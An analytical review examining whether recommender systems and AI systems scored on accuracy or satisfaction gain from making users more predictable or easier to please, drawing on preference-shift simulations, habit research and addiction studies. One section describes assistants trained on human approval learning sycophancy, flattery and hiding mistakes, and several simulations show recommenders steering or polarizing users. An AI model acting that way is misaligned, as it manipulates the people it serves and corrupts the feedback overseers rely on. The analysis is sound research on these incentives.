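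The main example is a school district that forecasts which pupils will fail to graduate. If teachers then help those pupils graduate, the forecasts look wrong. A district that judged its system only by accuracy would have a reason to withhold the help.

Hardt and colleagues' running example is a video platform that forecasts watch time and measures its errors by squared error. Suppose one viewer watches for either 0 or 60 minutes a day, with equal odds, and the platform can't tell which. Its best forecast is 30 minutes, which is always off by 30, so the squared error is 900. The table compares this viewer with three viewers he could become.

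| Minutes watched each day | Best forecast | Squared error | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 60, with equal odds | 30 | 900 | 30 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 60 or 120, with equal odds | 90 | 900 | 90 |

A platform scored on accuracy does equally well whether the viewer always watches for an hour or never watches. If it can bring about either result, and leaving him alone keeps the error at 900, all of its best policies change him. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the objective therefore creates an incentive to change his preferences, but it doesn't favour either direction. If one change were even slightly easier to make, the platform would choose that one, and boring someone is probably easier than enthralling him. In practice, a platform that drove its viewers away would soon have nobody's behaviour to predict, but that is a reason to value something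 besides accuracy.

A platform scored on watch time would rank the same four people differently. Someone who watches 60 minutes every day scores higher than someone who watches nothing, and someone who unpredictably watches either 60 or 120 minutes scores higher still. If a person goes from always watching 60 minutes to watching either 60 or 120, the squared error rises from 0 to 900, but the watch-time score also rises by half.

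Many platforms presumably care about both viewing time and accurate forecasts. Suppose the score is the average number of minutes watched minus λ times the squared forecast error. The unpredictable viewer then scores 90 − 900λ and the reliable one scores 60, so the reliable viewer scores higher only if λ is above 1/30. Below that, the platform gains by making the reliable viewer less predictable, because the extra viewing outweighs the forecast errors.

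The example also shows that the ceiling on steering can be far above the gain the platform can achieve. With forecasts and watch times between 0 and 60, an extra minute of viewing changes the squared error by at most 120. If the platform can shift the original viewer by one minute a day on average, the ceiling on its gain is 4 × 120 × 1 = 480. The best it can do is get him to watch for 1 minute instead of 0 and 59 instead of 60, which lowers the error from 900 to 841, a gain of 59.

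### Satisfaction without forecasts

The most developed theory of systems scored on satisfaction comes from Carroll and colleagues (2024). It extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of making choices step by step. An ordinary process has a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, and a single reward function R, which assigns a value to each step and never changes.

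In their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, there is also a set Θ of preference states. Each state θ has a reward function R_θ of its own, and the rule becomes

T(s_t+1, θ_t+1 | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

so that an action can affect the person's next preference state as well as their next situation. The model leaves open which of the person's preference states should judge a given step. If no policy is best according to every preference state that the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous, and whoever designs the system has to choose an objective. Real-time reward is one such choice.

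This model does not include forecasts or forecast errors. The system loses 100 once by converting Bob to conspiracy theories and gains 100 each time it shows him the material afterwards. Converting him doesn't make him more predictable, because he dislikes the material before his conversion and likes it afterwards, so anyone who knows which state he is in can forecast his reaction without error.

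Bob could even become less predictable. After his conversion, he might react to each showing with +300 or −100, with equal odds. His average reaction would still be +100, so converting him would still give a higher total on average when there are more than two steps. But his reactions were perfectly predictable before the conversion, and each would now have one bit of uncertainty.

The general theorem doesn't involve forecasting either. Under it, an irreversible change of preferences is worthwhile over a long enough horizon if it brings a lasting rise in reward. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases where nothing is random, so the incentive would exist even for a system that could foresee everything the person will ever do. A system scored only on the accuracy of its forecasts would have no reason to change a person it could already predict perfectly.

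A satisfaction objective can still reward predictability, but only as far as wrong guesses cost the system some satisfaction.

### What ratings reward

AI assistants rarely get their score from a running total of clicks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies from a language model, and training pushes the model towards the kind of reply that they choose. Carroll and colleagues liken this to an objective they call final reward:

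U_FR = Σ_t R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Final reward scores every step using θ_H, the person's preference state at the end of the interaction, even steps that took place before the person had those preferences. Converting Bob reduces real-time reward by 100 at the first step, but the same step scores +100 under final reward, which uses the preferences he has after conversion. The incentive to convert him therefore exists even with a horizon of one step.

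On this view, an assistant can improve its score by influencing the person who judges the reply. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear, as well as some deceptive behaviour. They write that, without special precautions, training may lead a model to win people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They present this as an interpretation and do not test it. They also list this training method as an example of myopic reward, in which only the current step counts, so it only partly resembles final reward.

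All three tactics make a person easier to please. Someone who doesn't know about a mistake will accept a reply they would otherwise have rejected, and satisfying them this way takes the assistant less work than getting the answer right. But hiding a mistake changes what the person believes about one reply, and they may be just as demanding about the next. This is a much smaller change than the change in Alice, who ended up content with a diet she had once wanted to avoid.

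The form of the rating also matters. Suppose flattery puts a person in such a good mood that every reply seems two points better on a ten-point scale. The assistant gains two points if the person scores each reply, but nothing if they choose between two replies, because both seem better by the same amount. Comparisons reward whatever makes one reply look better than the other, which a general lowering of standards doesn't do. An assistant that learns from scores, or from whether users come back, has more to gain from people being easier to please.

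Whether training rewards changing users' preferences also depends on who does the rating. If hired raters supply the comparisons and other people use the finished assistant, a change in the users' preferences comes too late to affect the assistant's score, unless their reactions are used in later training. The assistant may still flatter users because flattery worked on the raters.

Training an assistant on people's approval gives it little incentive to make them more predictable. Developers often train a separate model to forecast which reply people will prefer, then use its forecasts as the assistant's reward. The forecasting model is scored on accuracy, but it learns from comparisons that people have already made and has no way to influence them. The assistant can influence people, but it is scored on their approval rather than on how well it predicts them.

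### Is predictability only a means?

A sceptic could conclude from this that there is only one incentive. Platforms predict what people will like in order to give it to them, so making a user more predictable helps the platform only by letting it please that user more often. The satisfaction score already includes that benefit, so treating predictability as a separate incentive would count it twice.

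Russell's own reasoning fits this objection well, since he treats predictability as a means to clicks and revenue. Shmueli and Tafti quote him in support of their argument, but the platform they describe makes money by selling forecasts to an insurer, which would pay just as much if every driver in the sample hated the app.

Some companies offer other businesses predictions of how people will behave. Shmueli and Tafti give examples of these "prediction products", a term they take from Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Google Analytics estimates for businesses the probability that a visitor to their site or app will make a purchase within seven days, and the probability that a recently active user will not come back in that time. Facebook has offered advertisers forecasts of how loyal its users will be to a brand. The law professor Frank Pasquale worried that once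 Facebook had made such a prediction, it would have "a financial interest in making it true".

Satisfaction is as much a means to making money as accuracy is, so the sceptic, who might reply that these companies only want money, can't dismiss accuracy on that ground. The objection holds only if predictability can make money solely by satisfying users. Selling forecasts is a counterexample, because the drivers in the scenario get nothing out of being predictable and some of them may crash.

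It is unclear how often a seller of forecasts would act on this incentive. A platform that manipulates only its sample will disappoint the buyer when it stops and the forecasts get worse. It may also lose money on the manipulation, because bringing a keen user down to a low forecast means sending fewer notifications and giving up some of the engagement that advertisers pay for. So the scheme makes sense only if the forecasts earn more than the lost engagement, and Shmueli and Tafti estimate neither amount. Hardt and colleagues are similarly cautious, citing Shmueli and Tafti when they write that predictability "may be an objective worth pursuing" for firms that rely on forecasts.

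Some systems are in between, such as advertising auctions that run on predicted click probabilities. A company's data science team may also have to show its managers that its model is accurate, however the company makes money. Shmueli and Tafti mention this pressure as one reason a team might "improve" its forecasts by changing people, perhaps without realizing it.

The sceptic is largely right about recommenders and assistants scored only on clicks, watch time or ratings. Their objectives contain no term for predictability, so its value depends entirely on how much a wrong guess lowers their score, as in the worked example with items A and B.

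A system rewarded for pleasing people can also have an incentive to make them more predictable. If wrong guesses are all that keep its score down, and changing the person is the only way to prevent them, then every policy that scores best will make the person more predictable. Carroll and colleagues' definition counts that as an incentive, even though the system isn't rewarded for accurate forecasts. Unlike a forecast seller's incentive, this one depends on the circumstances. If a video service starts showing its viewers ten films at once instead of picking one for them, it has less reason to make them predictable, while a company that sells forecasts of which film they will choose has as much reason as before.

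## What the published simulations actually reward

Whether making people more predictable raises a recommender's score depends on the circumstances, which the programmer chooses in a simulation. Changing simulated users can raise the score only if the programmer has made some kinds of user more rewarding than others. To tell which incentive a simulation demonstrates, we need to know how the recommender is scored and why some simulated users produce higher scores than others.

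### Preferences on a circle

In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, each user's preferences and each item are directions on a circle. The value a user gets from an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Items are spread evenly around the circle, and users' preferences start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

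At each step the recommender picks one of six slates, each a mixture of items centred on a different direction with a spread of 60°. The simulated user chooses an item, and their preferences may then change. To model this change, Carroll and colleagues adapt an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Simulated users expect future slates to resemble the current one, so they drift towards preferences that such slates would satisfy better.

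The choice parameter β, which is higher when choices are less random, depends on where a person is on the circle. It has peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. The paper's abstract describes an incentive to make preferences "easier to satisfy", but according to the description of the set-up, the peaks are there to showcase incentives "to make users more predictable".

*Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on how to recognise goal-directed systems, takes up the second description. It cites the simulation paper, among others, for the suggestion that extreme views bring more clicks because they are easier to predict. But the simulation places preferences on a circle, where no position is more extreme than another. People at 270° are predictable only because the programmers gave them a high β.

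### Why less random choices score higher

Only β can explain why some people score higher than others in this simulation. Content is equally plentiful in every direction. Everyone's tastes are also equally strong, because their preferences have the same length, so a perfect match is worth the same to everyone.

The table shows how much β matters. Its figures are calculated from the choice formula and do not appear in the paper. It gives the average value per choice for a slate that covers the whole circle evenly and for one centred exactly on the person's preference. The last row shows how uncertain a forecaster who knows the person's preferences would be about which of 36 directions the person will pick from the even slate.

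| | β = 1 (as at 80°) | β = 4 (as at 270°) |
|---|---|---|
| Average value, even slate | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Average value, centred slate | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Uncertainty, even slate | 4.87 bits | 3.69 bits |

So the gain comes from less noise in people's choices. People at 270° pick fewer items they don't much like. The gain is smaller with a centred slate because that slate contains fewer bad items to pick by mistake.

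The abstract isn't wrong, though. When the recommender makes someone's choices less noisy, it also makes that person easier to satisfy, because someone who chooses well gets more satisfaction from the same slate. The simulation can't show whether a system would still change people if it could make them only easier to please or only more predictable.

### Engagement and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one to maximize engagement, measured by the preferences people have at the time (real-time reward). They then revalued the items people had chosen using people's initial preferences and, separately, the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that showed random content, which stands in for having no recommender.

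They also trained versions with a penalty for shifting preferences. Each figure below is a total over the interaction, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
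| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system gets the most engagement, but the items people end up choosing have slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The system pushes people's preferences towards 270°, and the myopic system does the same less strongly. With random content, preferences drift towards 80°.

The penalty uses a measure of how far preferences have moved from a path that the designers consider safe:

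D = Σ_t E[x_tᵀu_t − x_tᵀu_t^safe]

where x_t is the item the person picks, u_t is their actual preferences and u_t^safe is their preferences on the safe path. In words, D is how much more the person values their choices than they would have with the safe preferences. The initial preferences serve as one safe path and the preferences under random content as another. The penalized system maximizes engagement minus a multiple of each D. With the weights that Carroll and colleagues chose, this amounts to maximizing the sum of the three scores in the table.

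That sum is about 16 for the penalized long-horizon system and about 6 for the unpenalized one. In this simulation the penalty works well but reduces engagement somewhat.

### A fall in noise that the distance cannot register

The distance D can be zero even when a recommender has made someone's choices less random. This is an inference from the formula, not a result that Carroll and colleagues report. If the recommender leaves the direction of the person's preferences alone, u_t equals u_t^safe at every step. Lower noise changes which items x_t the person picks, but each item gets the same value in both terms, so D is zero however far the noise has fallen.

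For example, if a person stays at 130° and sees even slates while their β rises from 1 to 4, their average engagement nearly doubles, from 0.45 to 0.86 per choice. The uncertainty about their choices falls from 4.87 bits to 3.69. D is 0 before and after, so the penalty doesn't reduce the incentive to make this person more predictable.

This can't happen in the published simulation, because β depends only on direction. The recommender can make people less random only by changing the direction of their preferences, and D detects that change. With real people, noise could fall without a change in direction. That drop might be harmless, since someone who more reliably picks what they like is better off by their own standards. But D can miss it, which is a problem if the aim is to detect systems that make people more predictable.

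D would respond if preferences became more intense. If preferences could differ in length and a recommender doubled the length of someone's preferences, their choices would be worth twice as much to them as on the safe path, and D would be positive whenever they chose things they liked. D would detect one way of making people easier to please but miss one way of making them more predictable.

D isn't a reliable measure of direction either. If someone moves from 130° to 270° and then picks an item at 200°, the item is 70° from both, so that step adds nothing to D. D can also be negative, as it is for the penalized long-horizon system, whose users made choices that suited their initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28).

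### Runs that would separate the incentives

A few changes to the program would show which incentive is at work. No published simulation appears to have made these comparisons.

The first is to fix β at 1 everywhere and make content more plentiful near 270°. The six slates would also have to depend on the catalogue, because the recommender can now fill a slate with any kind of item, however scarce. If long-horizon training still moved people to 270°, the gain would come from supply. To check that people hadn't become more predictable, the experimenter could give everyone the same even slate before and after. With β fixed, the uncertainty would be 4.87 bits wherever people had ended up.

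The reverse is to keep content even and let β vary, as the published simulation does, but make β a separate trait that recommendations can change without changing the person's preferences. A long-horizon system could then raise engagement while D stayed at zero.

Testing the effect of intensity requires a separate run, in which preference vectors could grow longer while β fell in proportion. People would then make the same choices from every slate and be no easier to predict, but each choice would have a higher value.

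Another useful test would be to run the simulation with β, supply and intensity all constant. Some steering might remain even then, because the recommender doesn't know exactly where each person is on the circle. Moving people to the same spot would make them easier to recommend for, since the recommender would need to learn less about each of them.

### Recommenders selected for accuracy

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a more direct case, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by steering its users as well as by learning about them. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm itself causes in the data.

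They also use the phrase "easier to satisfy", but only for systems trained on human feedback, which might do better by changing the preferences behind that feedback. Each phrase therefore suits the objective it is used with.

Their simplest experiment has no users. A program forecasts two random numbers that average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best forecast that doesn't influence the numbers is zero for both. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current loss, on average, and removes the other number's variance from the next one. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to satisfaction, so it isolates the reward for making the world more predictable.

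Ordinary training almost never produced learners that made their own later forecasts easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, this often did produce such learners. Each learner still trained only on its current error, but the selection step favoured those that had already made their forecasts easier.

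The same paper simulates a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender predicts which article a reader will click and puts one type of article at the top. Seeing an article always increases a reader type's interest in similar ones. Reader types visit more often if the top article interests them.

After each change, the program rescales a reader type's interests to a fixed overall length, so readers can't become keener on every topic at once. Interest in one topic grows at the expense of others, which can make readers' interests more lopsided and their clicks easier to forecast.

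When population-based training selected for accuracy, accuracy improved faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, typically leaving only one type after a few hundred steps. The mix can change without anyone's preferences changing, because readers who find little of interest stop coming. The recommender then has fewer types to learn about, which someone looking only at the site's forecast error could mistake for individual readers becoming more predictable.

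Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shifts into the environment; their finding is that selection can increase them. The extra shift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the printed formulas, under which even the reader with the most lopsided interests would click the most likely of the ten article types only about 24% of the time. Either the program scaled interests differently, or accuracy meant something other than the share of clicks predicted correctly.

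*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reuses this news site to test an objective designed to remove the incentive to manipulate readers. It reports that removing the incentive does not guarantee safety in an unstable environment. This is unsurprising here because every article shown increases interest in its topic, whatever the recommender's objective.

### Clicks from polarized readers

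*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that earns 1 point per click and nothing for accurate forecasts. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other article.

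When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the program multiplies the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps that chance at 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this rule on studies suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, though they describe the rule as greatly simplified.

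The trained recommender spends roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user is on. In the second quarter it mostly shows articles from the opposing side, and after that mostly articles from the user's own side. For the strong-left user, showing an opposing article lowers expected clicks by 0.3, since the chance of a click is 10% instead of 40%. Once the user has reached the limit, each left-wing article gets 0.35 more expected clicks than before.

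Users become easier to please, in that they accept more of what one source offers. They are no less likely to click on the other two sources, so these "polarized" users have not become more hostile to the other side.

Users also become slightly more predictable, but this depends on where the simulation limits the chance of a click. When the strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article rises from 40% to the limit of 75%, the uncertainty about each click falls from 0.97 bits to 0.81. With a limit of 60%, the uncertainty would have ended at the same 0.97 bits, although the recommender would still have gained clicks. With a limit of 100%, it would have fallen to zero. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the limit arbitrary and say they set one because users who clicked on everything from their own side would be unrealistic.

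The recommender cannot change the centrist user's preferences, and it mostly offers this user centrist articles. This suggests that it shows the other users an unusual sequence because it can change their preferences.

The gain was small, however, because a crude rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best got a similar number of clicks. Yet the system learned the polarizing strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training. A system may therefore learn to change people even when leaving them mostly alone would earn nearly as much reward.

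### Newer simulations and real users

More recent simulations often change the recommender and measure the effect on users. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) changes only the step that reorders videos before the user sees them. Reordering for diversity moved the peak of addictive behaviour from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 minutes. But the videos it brought in were less popular as well as more varied, so it isn't clear which difference caused the shift. The result also doesn't distinguish between making users easier to predict and making them easier to please.

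*Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) tracks variety of content and satisfaction separately. Language models played 20 users, who reacted to five videos in each round. Among users who watched for gratification, variety fell sharply in the first few rounds and then partly recovered, and satisfaction followed the same pattern. If a narrower range of videos makes people easier to predict, these users became less satisfied as they became more predictable, and more satisfied as they became less predictable. But variety of content isn't the same as forecast error, so this is only a hint.

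*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) changes one thing about the user, turning five-star ratings in their history into one-star ratings. It keeps the item on offer the same and checks that the simulator's engagement forecast changes. This tests whether the forecast depends on the user's tastes, but not which tastes a recommender would benefit from producing. The paper calls its simulator a useful stand-in for reward, "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

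Simulations can show that a training method will exploit a way of changing people if one exists, but not that one exists in real people or how strong it is. Carroll and colleagues write that they chose their set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will have this property. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which simulates feedback between recommenders and users, likewise warns that modelling choices critically shape the results.

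Real users may also resist having their preferences changed. The simulated users in the three older papers cannot protect their preferences by ignoring what they see. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes skip recommendations on purpose to keep their preferences from shifting, and cites surveys in which users choose strategically what to consume. Resistance would make steering slower and harder, whether a system gained from making people easier to predict or easier to please.

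Learning the simulator from data would avoid some of the guesswork, and Carroll and colleagues tried this with 7,500 simulated histories. Their learned model ranked the long-horizon recommenders correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalized one was too high. The estimated value of people's choices, judged by their initial preferences, was 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. They could find this error because they had written the users' true preferences themselves, but with real users they would have no true figure for comparison.

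## Habit and compulsive use, where both changes seem to occur together

Real people form habits, while simulated users change only as their programmers allow. A habit seems to make a person both more predictable and easier to please. Someone who opens the same app every time they sit down on a bus is easy to predict, and the company behind the app hardly has to do anything to get the next visit. Compulsive use looks like a stronger version of the same change.

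### What a habit is

In psychology, a habit is a response that a cue triggers and that persists even when its outcome has lost its value. Psychologists contrast habits with goal-directed actions, which a person or animal performs to get a result and gives up when the result is no longer worth having.

Researchers usually tell them apart with the outcome-devaluation test, which they began using on rats in the 1980s. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, most commonly by pairing it with an injection that makes the rat ill, according to *Place vs. Response Learning*. Finally, the rat gets the lever back and the experimenter counts the presses. The lever now delivers no food, so the rat can't relearn what pressing leads to. If the rat stops pressing, it was acting to get the food, but if it keeps pressing, researchers call the behaviour a habit.

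The test has been hard to transfer to people. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López et al., 2026) describes an influential experiment in which people pressed keys to earn snacks, some for one day and some for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack, while the one-day group pressed less. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference.

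Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that some of the people who kept pressing still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of snacks, so that a response that had earned money now lost it. The length of training made no difference, and most students adjusted their behaviour. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the new rules.

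Turner and Balleine (2023) argue in *Stimulus control of habits* that even real persistence isn't enough to establish a habit, because it only rules out a goal-directed action, and a researcher also has to show that the cue controls the response. Habits seem to appear when people have to respond very quickly, but *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports that two tests give different results under time pressure.

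Laboratory experiments therefore offer little support for the claim that an app has given its users habits in the strict sense. But people in these experiments pressed keys for only three days, so the results are a poor guide to the effects of checking a phone for years.

### A cheaper visit

When a cue triggers a response, there is less choice noise for anyone who can see the cue. The addiction researchers Robinson and Berridge retell a story about a psychologist who was explaining to a visitor that eating an apple is a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that the psychologist was smoking as he spoke. He had lit the cigarette automatically because he had just finished eating. A forecaster could have predicted that cigarette from knowing when he ate, but not from knowing only how many he smoked a day.

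*What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023) uses this link to measure habits in the field. The method, which Buyalskaya (2021) developed in a doctoral thesis, finds the circumstances that best predict each person's behaviour and then tracks how predictable the person becomes. A habit has formed when predictability levels off at a high value. This typically took months for gym attendance (over 12 million observations) and weeks for handwashing in hospitals (over 40 million observations).

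Predictability alone doesn't prove that these are habits, since someone who loves a Monday class will also turn up every Monday. But the same study found that the more predictable gymgoers responded less to a programme that encouraged people to go more often, which is roughly what one would expect if their behaviour no longer depended much on its rewards.

A habit also makes the next use easier to bring about. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe habits as a way of saving mental effort. Because the person has less to decide, the provider needs to do less to persuade him. Suppose a video app can open with a licensed film, which costs it 3 units, or with an amateur clip, which costs nothing. At first, a viewer opens the app only when he expects the film. Once opening it has become a habit, he opens it whether or not he expects the film, so the app can get a visit without paying for one.

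But he enjoys the clip no more than he did before. To make him enjoy his visit as much as he enjoys the film, the app's owners would still have to pay the 3 units. The habit has made him cheaper to engage but not cheaper to satisfy. This follows from the definition of a habit, because a response that persists when its outcome loses value can't be good evidence that the person values the outcome.

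### Becker and Murphy's model of addiction

Economists use the word habit more loosely, to mean that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. The standard model is the theory of rational addiction that Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988. In it, a person's well-being u depends on present use, c, and on a stock of past use, S, which builds up with use and fades without it. A harmful addiction has two features:

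∂²u/∂c∂S > 0 and ∂u/∂S < 0

In the model, a harmful addiction is one in which past use raises the marginal value of present use (the value of using a little more) but leaves the person worse off at any given level of present use. If past use instead leaves the person better off, the model describes a beneficial addiction, and exercise might be an example.

Here is an invented example. Let

u = (1 + S/2)c − c²/2 − S

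where c is hours of use a day, and let S move halfway towards c each day. Someone who has never used the app, and thinks only about today, will use it for 1 hour. This raises their well-being from 0 to 0.5. As S builds up, their use climbs towards 2 hours a day. Once it gets there, their well-being is 0 on a day when they use the app and −2 on a day when they don't.

Each day's use is now worth four times as much to them as at the start (2 instead of 0.5), but they are worse off than before they began to depend on it. They are also harder to satisfy, since one hour used to bring them to 0.5 and now no amount of use can do so on the same day.

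Becker and Murphy's model has no randomness, so by itself it doesn't imply that addicts are predictable. But if the person chooses each day between their usual amount and none, using Carroll and colleagues' choice formula with β = 1, the probability that they use the app rises from 62% to 88%. The uncertainty about their choice falls from 0.96 bits to 0.53. So this person is more predictable, easier to engage and harder to satisfy.

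User ratings could reward or punish this change, depending on the question. If the system asked whether users would rather have had today's session than none, an addicted user would answer more favorably than a new user. If it asked how well off they felt, the addicted user would answer less favorably.

In Becker and Murphy's theory, people foresee all of this. They take the future harm into account and start cutting down as soon as they learn that the price will rise. The user in my example does neither, and the evidence on social media suggests that real users are somewhere in between.

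### Wanting and liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) offer a psychological explanation of how demand can grow without enjoyment. They distinguish "liking", the pleasure of getting a reward, from "wanting", a pull towards it that cues can trigger. They argue that the brain chemical dopamine produces wanting but not liking. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain areas never ate voluntarily. But when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they still made the facial movements that rats make when they enjoy a taste.

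Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly to drug cues for months or years. They then want the drug more, even if they like it the same amount or less. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

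Robinson and Berridge once believed that dopamine caused pleasure. They point out that if it did, an addict with a sensitized dopamine system should enjoy the drug more, and might need less of it for the same enjoyment. The addict would clearly have become easier to satisfy. They add that nobody ever thought this was an accurate description of addiction.

Tolerance, as psychiatry defines it, is the opposite of becoming easier to please. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* explains that the diagnostic manual DSM-5 defines it as needing markedly more of a substance for the same effect, or getting a markedly smaller effect from the same amount.

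Wanting can make people predictable because it depends heavily on cues. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight. The craving begins towards the end, when they will soon be able to smoke, so anyone with the timetable could predict it.

Yet Robinson and Berridge object to reducing addiction to habit. Strong wanting could also explain why people persist after an outcome has lost its value. People who are addicted to illegal drugs also need ingenuity to find money, a supplier and a deal, often in new circumstances each day. We might be almost certain that such a person will get the drug today and have no idea how. A phone user doesn't need this ingenuity, because the phone is always with them. Compulsive phone use should therefore be easier to predict in detail than compulsive drug use, though this is a guess.

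If people come to want something more without liking it more, a system scored on engagement benefits because they return more reliably and with less encouragement. A system scored on enjoyment doesn't benefit, and if tolerance develops, it has to supply more to get the same score. A system can therefore make people more predictable and easier to please as measured by engagement, without making them easier to satisfy.

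### The digital addiction experiment

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran a large experiment on whether social media use has these features. They define addiction as habit formation, in the economists' sense, combined with self-control problems, which lead people to use more today than they would have chosen in advance.

The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers assigned two treatments independently and at random. One offered participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The other let participants set daily limits for each app, which in most cases they couldn't immediately override.

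The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group that had received them still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that for 12 minutes less. We would expect this if using the apps less today reduces demand for them tomorrow. The experiment wasn't an outcome-devaluation test, though, because nobody made the apps less rewarding.

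The participants predicted the lasting effect quite accurately but hardly acted on the prediction. They knew about the payments three weeks beforehand. Someone who looked ahead as Becker and Murphy assume would have started to cut down at once, to make the later reduction easier. In those weeks, the participants responded only 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for such a person, and may not have responded at all.

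The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid participants to set them, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limit-setting feature.

Allcott and colleagues then used their model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate is more than twice the measured effect of the limits because using the apps today makes people want them more tomorrow. Removing the temptation permanently would therefore also reduce how much people want the apps.

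The 31% depends on the model's assumptions, such as that demand changes linearly with price. The participants were volunteers rather than a representative sample, and the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the researchers expect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the subject, also relies on evidence from a field experiment.

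The experiment did not measure predictability. The closest result is that people in the control group underestimated their own future use by an average of about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Individual forecasts could have been much worse, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate in the average.

The study also didn't measure how easily people were satisfied, though it did ask about well-being. People paid to use their phones less scored higher on an overall index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better and avoid distraction. Their happiness and life satisfaction didn't change significantly. So they can't have been getting much satisfaction from the minutes they gave up, which fits the idea that it had become easier for the apps to engage people but not to please them.

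### Dependence on chatbots

The most informative recent experiment concerns AI companions and is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model more or less "relationship-seeking" by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal calculations, and randomly assigned each participant one of five versions. The most relationship-seeking version was warm, told jokes and claimed to have feelings and experiences, while the least was cold and formal.

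After the first conversation, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warmer models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, and the rest came from people growing fonder of the colder ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. The warmer models caused more of this separation distress (6 points more on average), and it rose more steeply among their users over the month. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. People who had talked to the warmer models also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

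Kirk and colleagues also looked at whether each person's ratings rose or fell. Wanting and liking rose together for 45% of people. For another 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency may be forming. That 23% probably includes some people whose ratings barely changed, since the four possible combinations account for everyone. The comparison between groups is better evidence. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

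This study measured, in one respect, how easy people were to please. Everyone had the same short daily conversation, so falling ratings mean that the same amount of use pleased people less. Users of the warm models became slightly harder to please, and users of the cold models slightly easier. The study did not measure predictability, and it couldn't measure how often people would have come back because the schedule was fixed.

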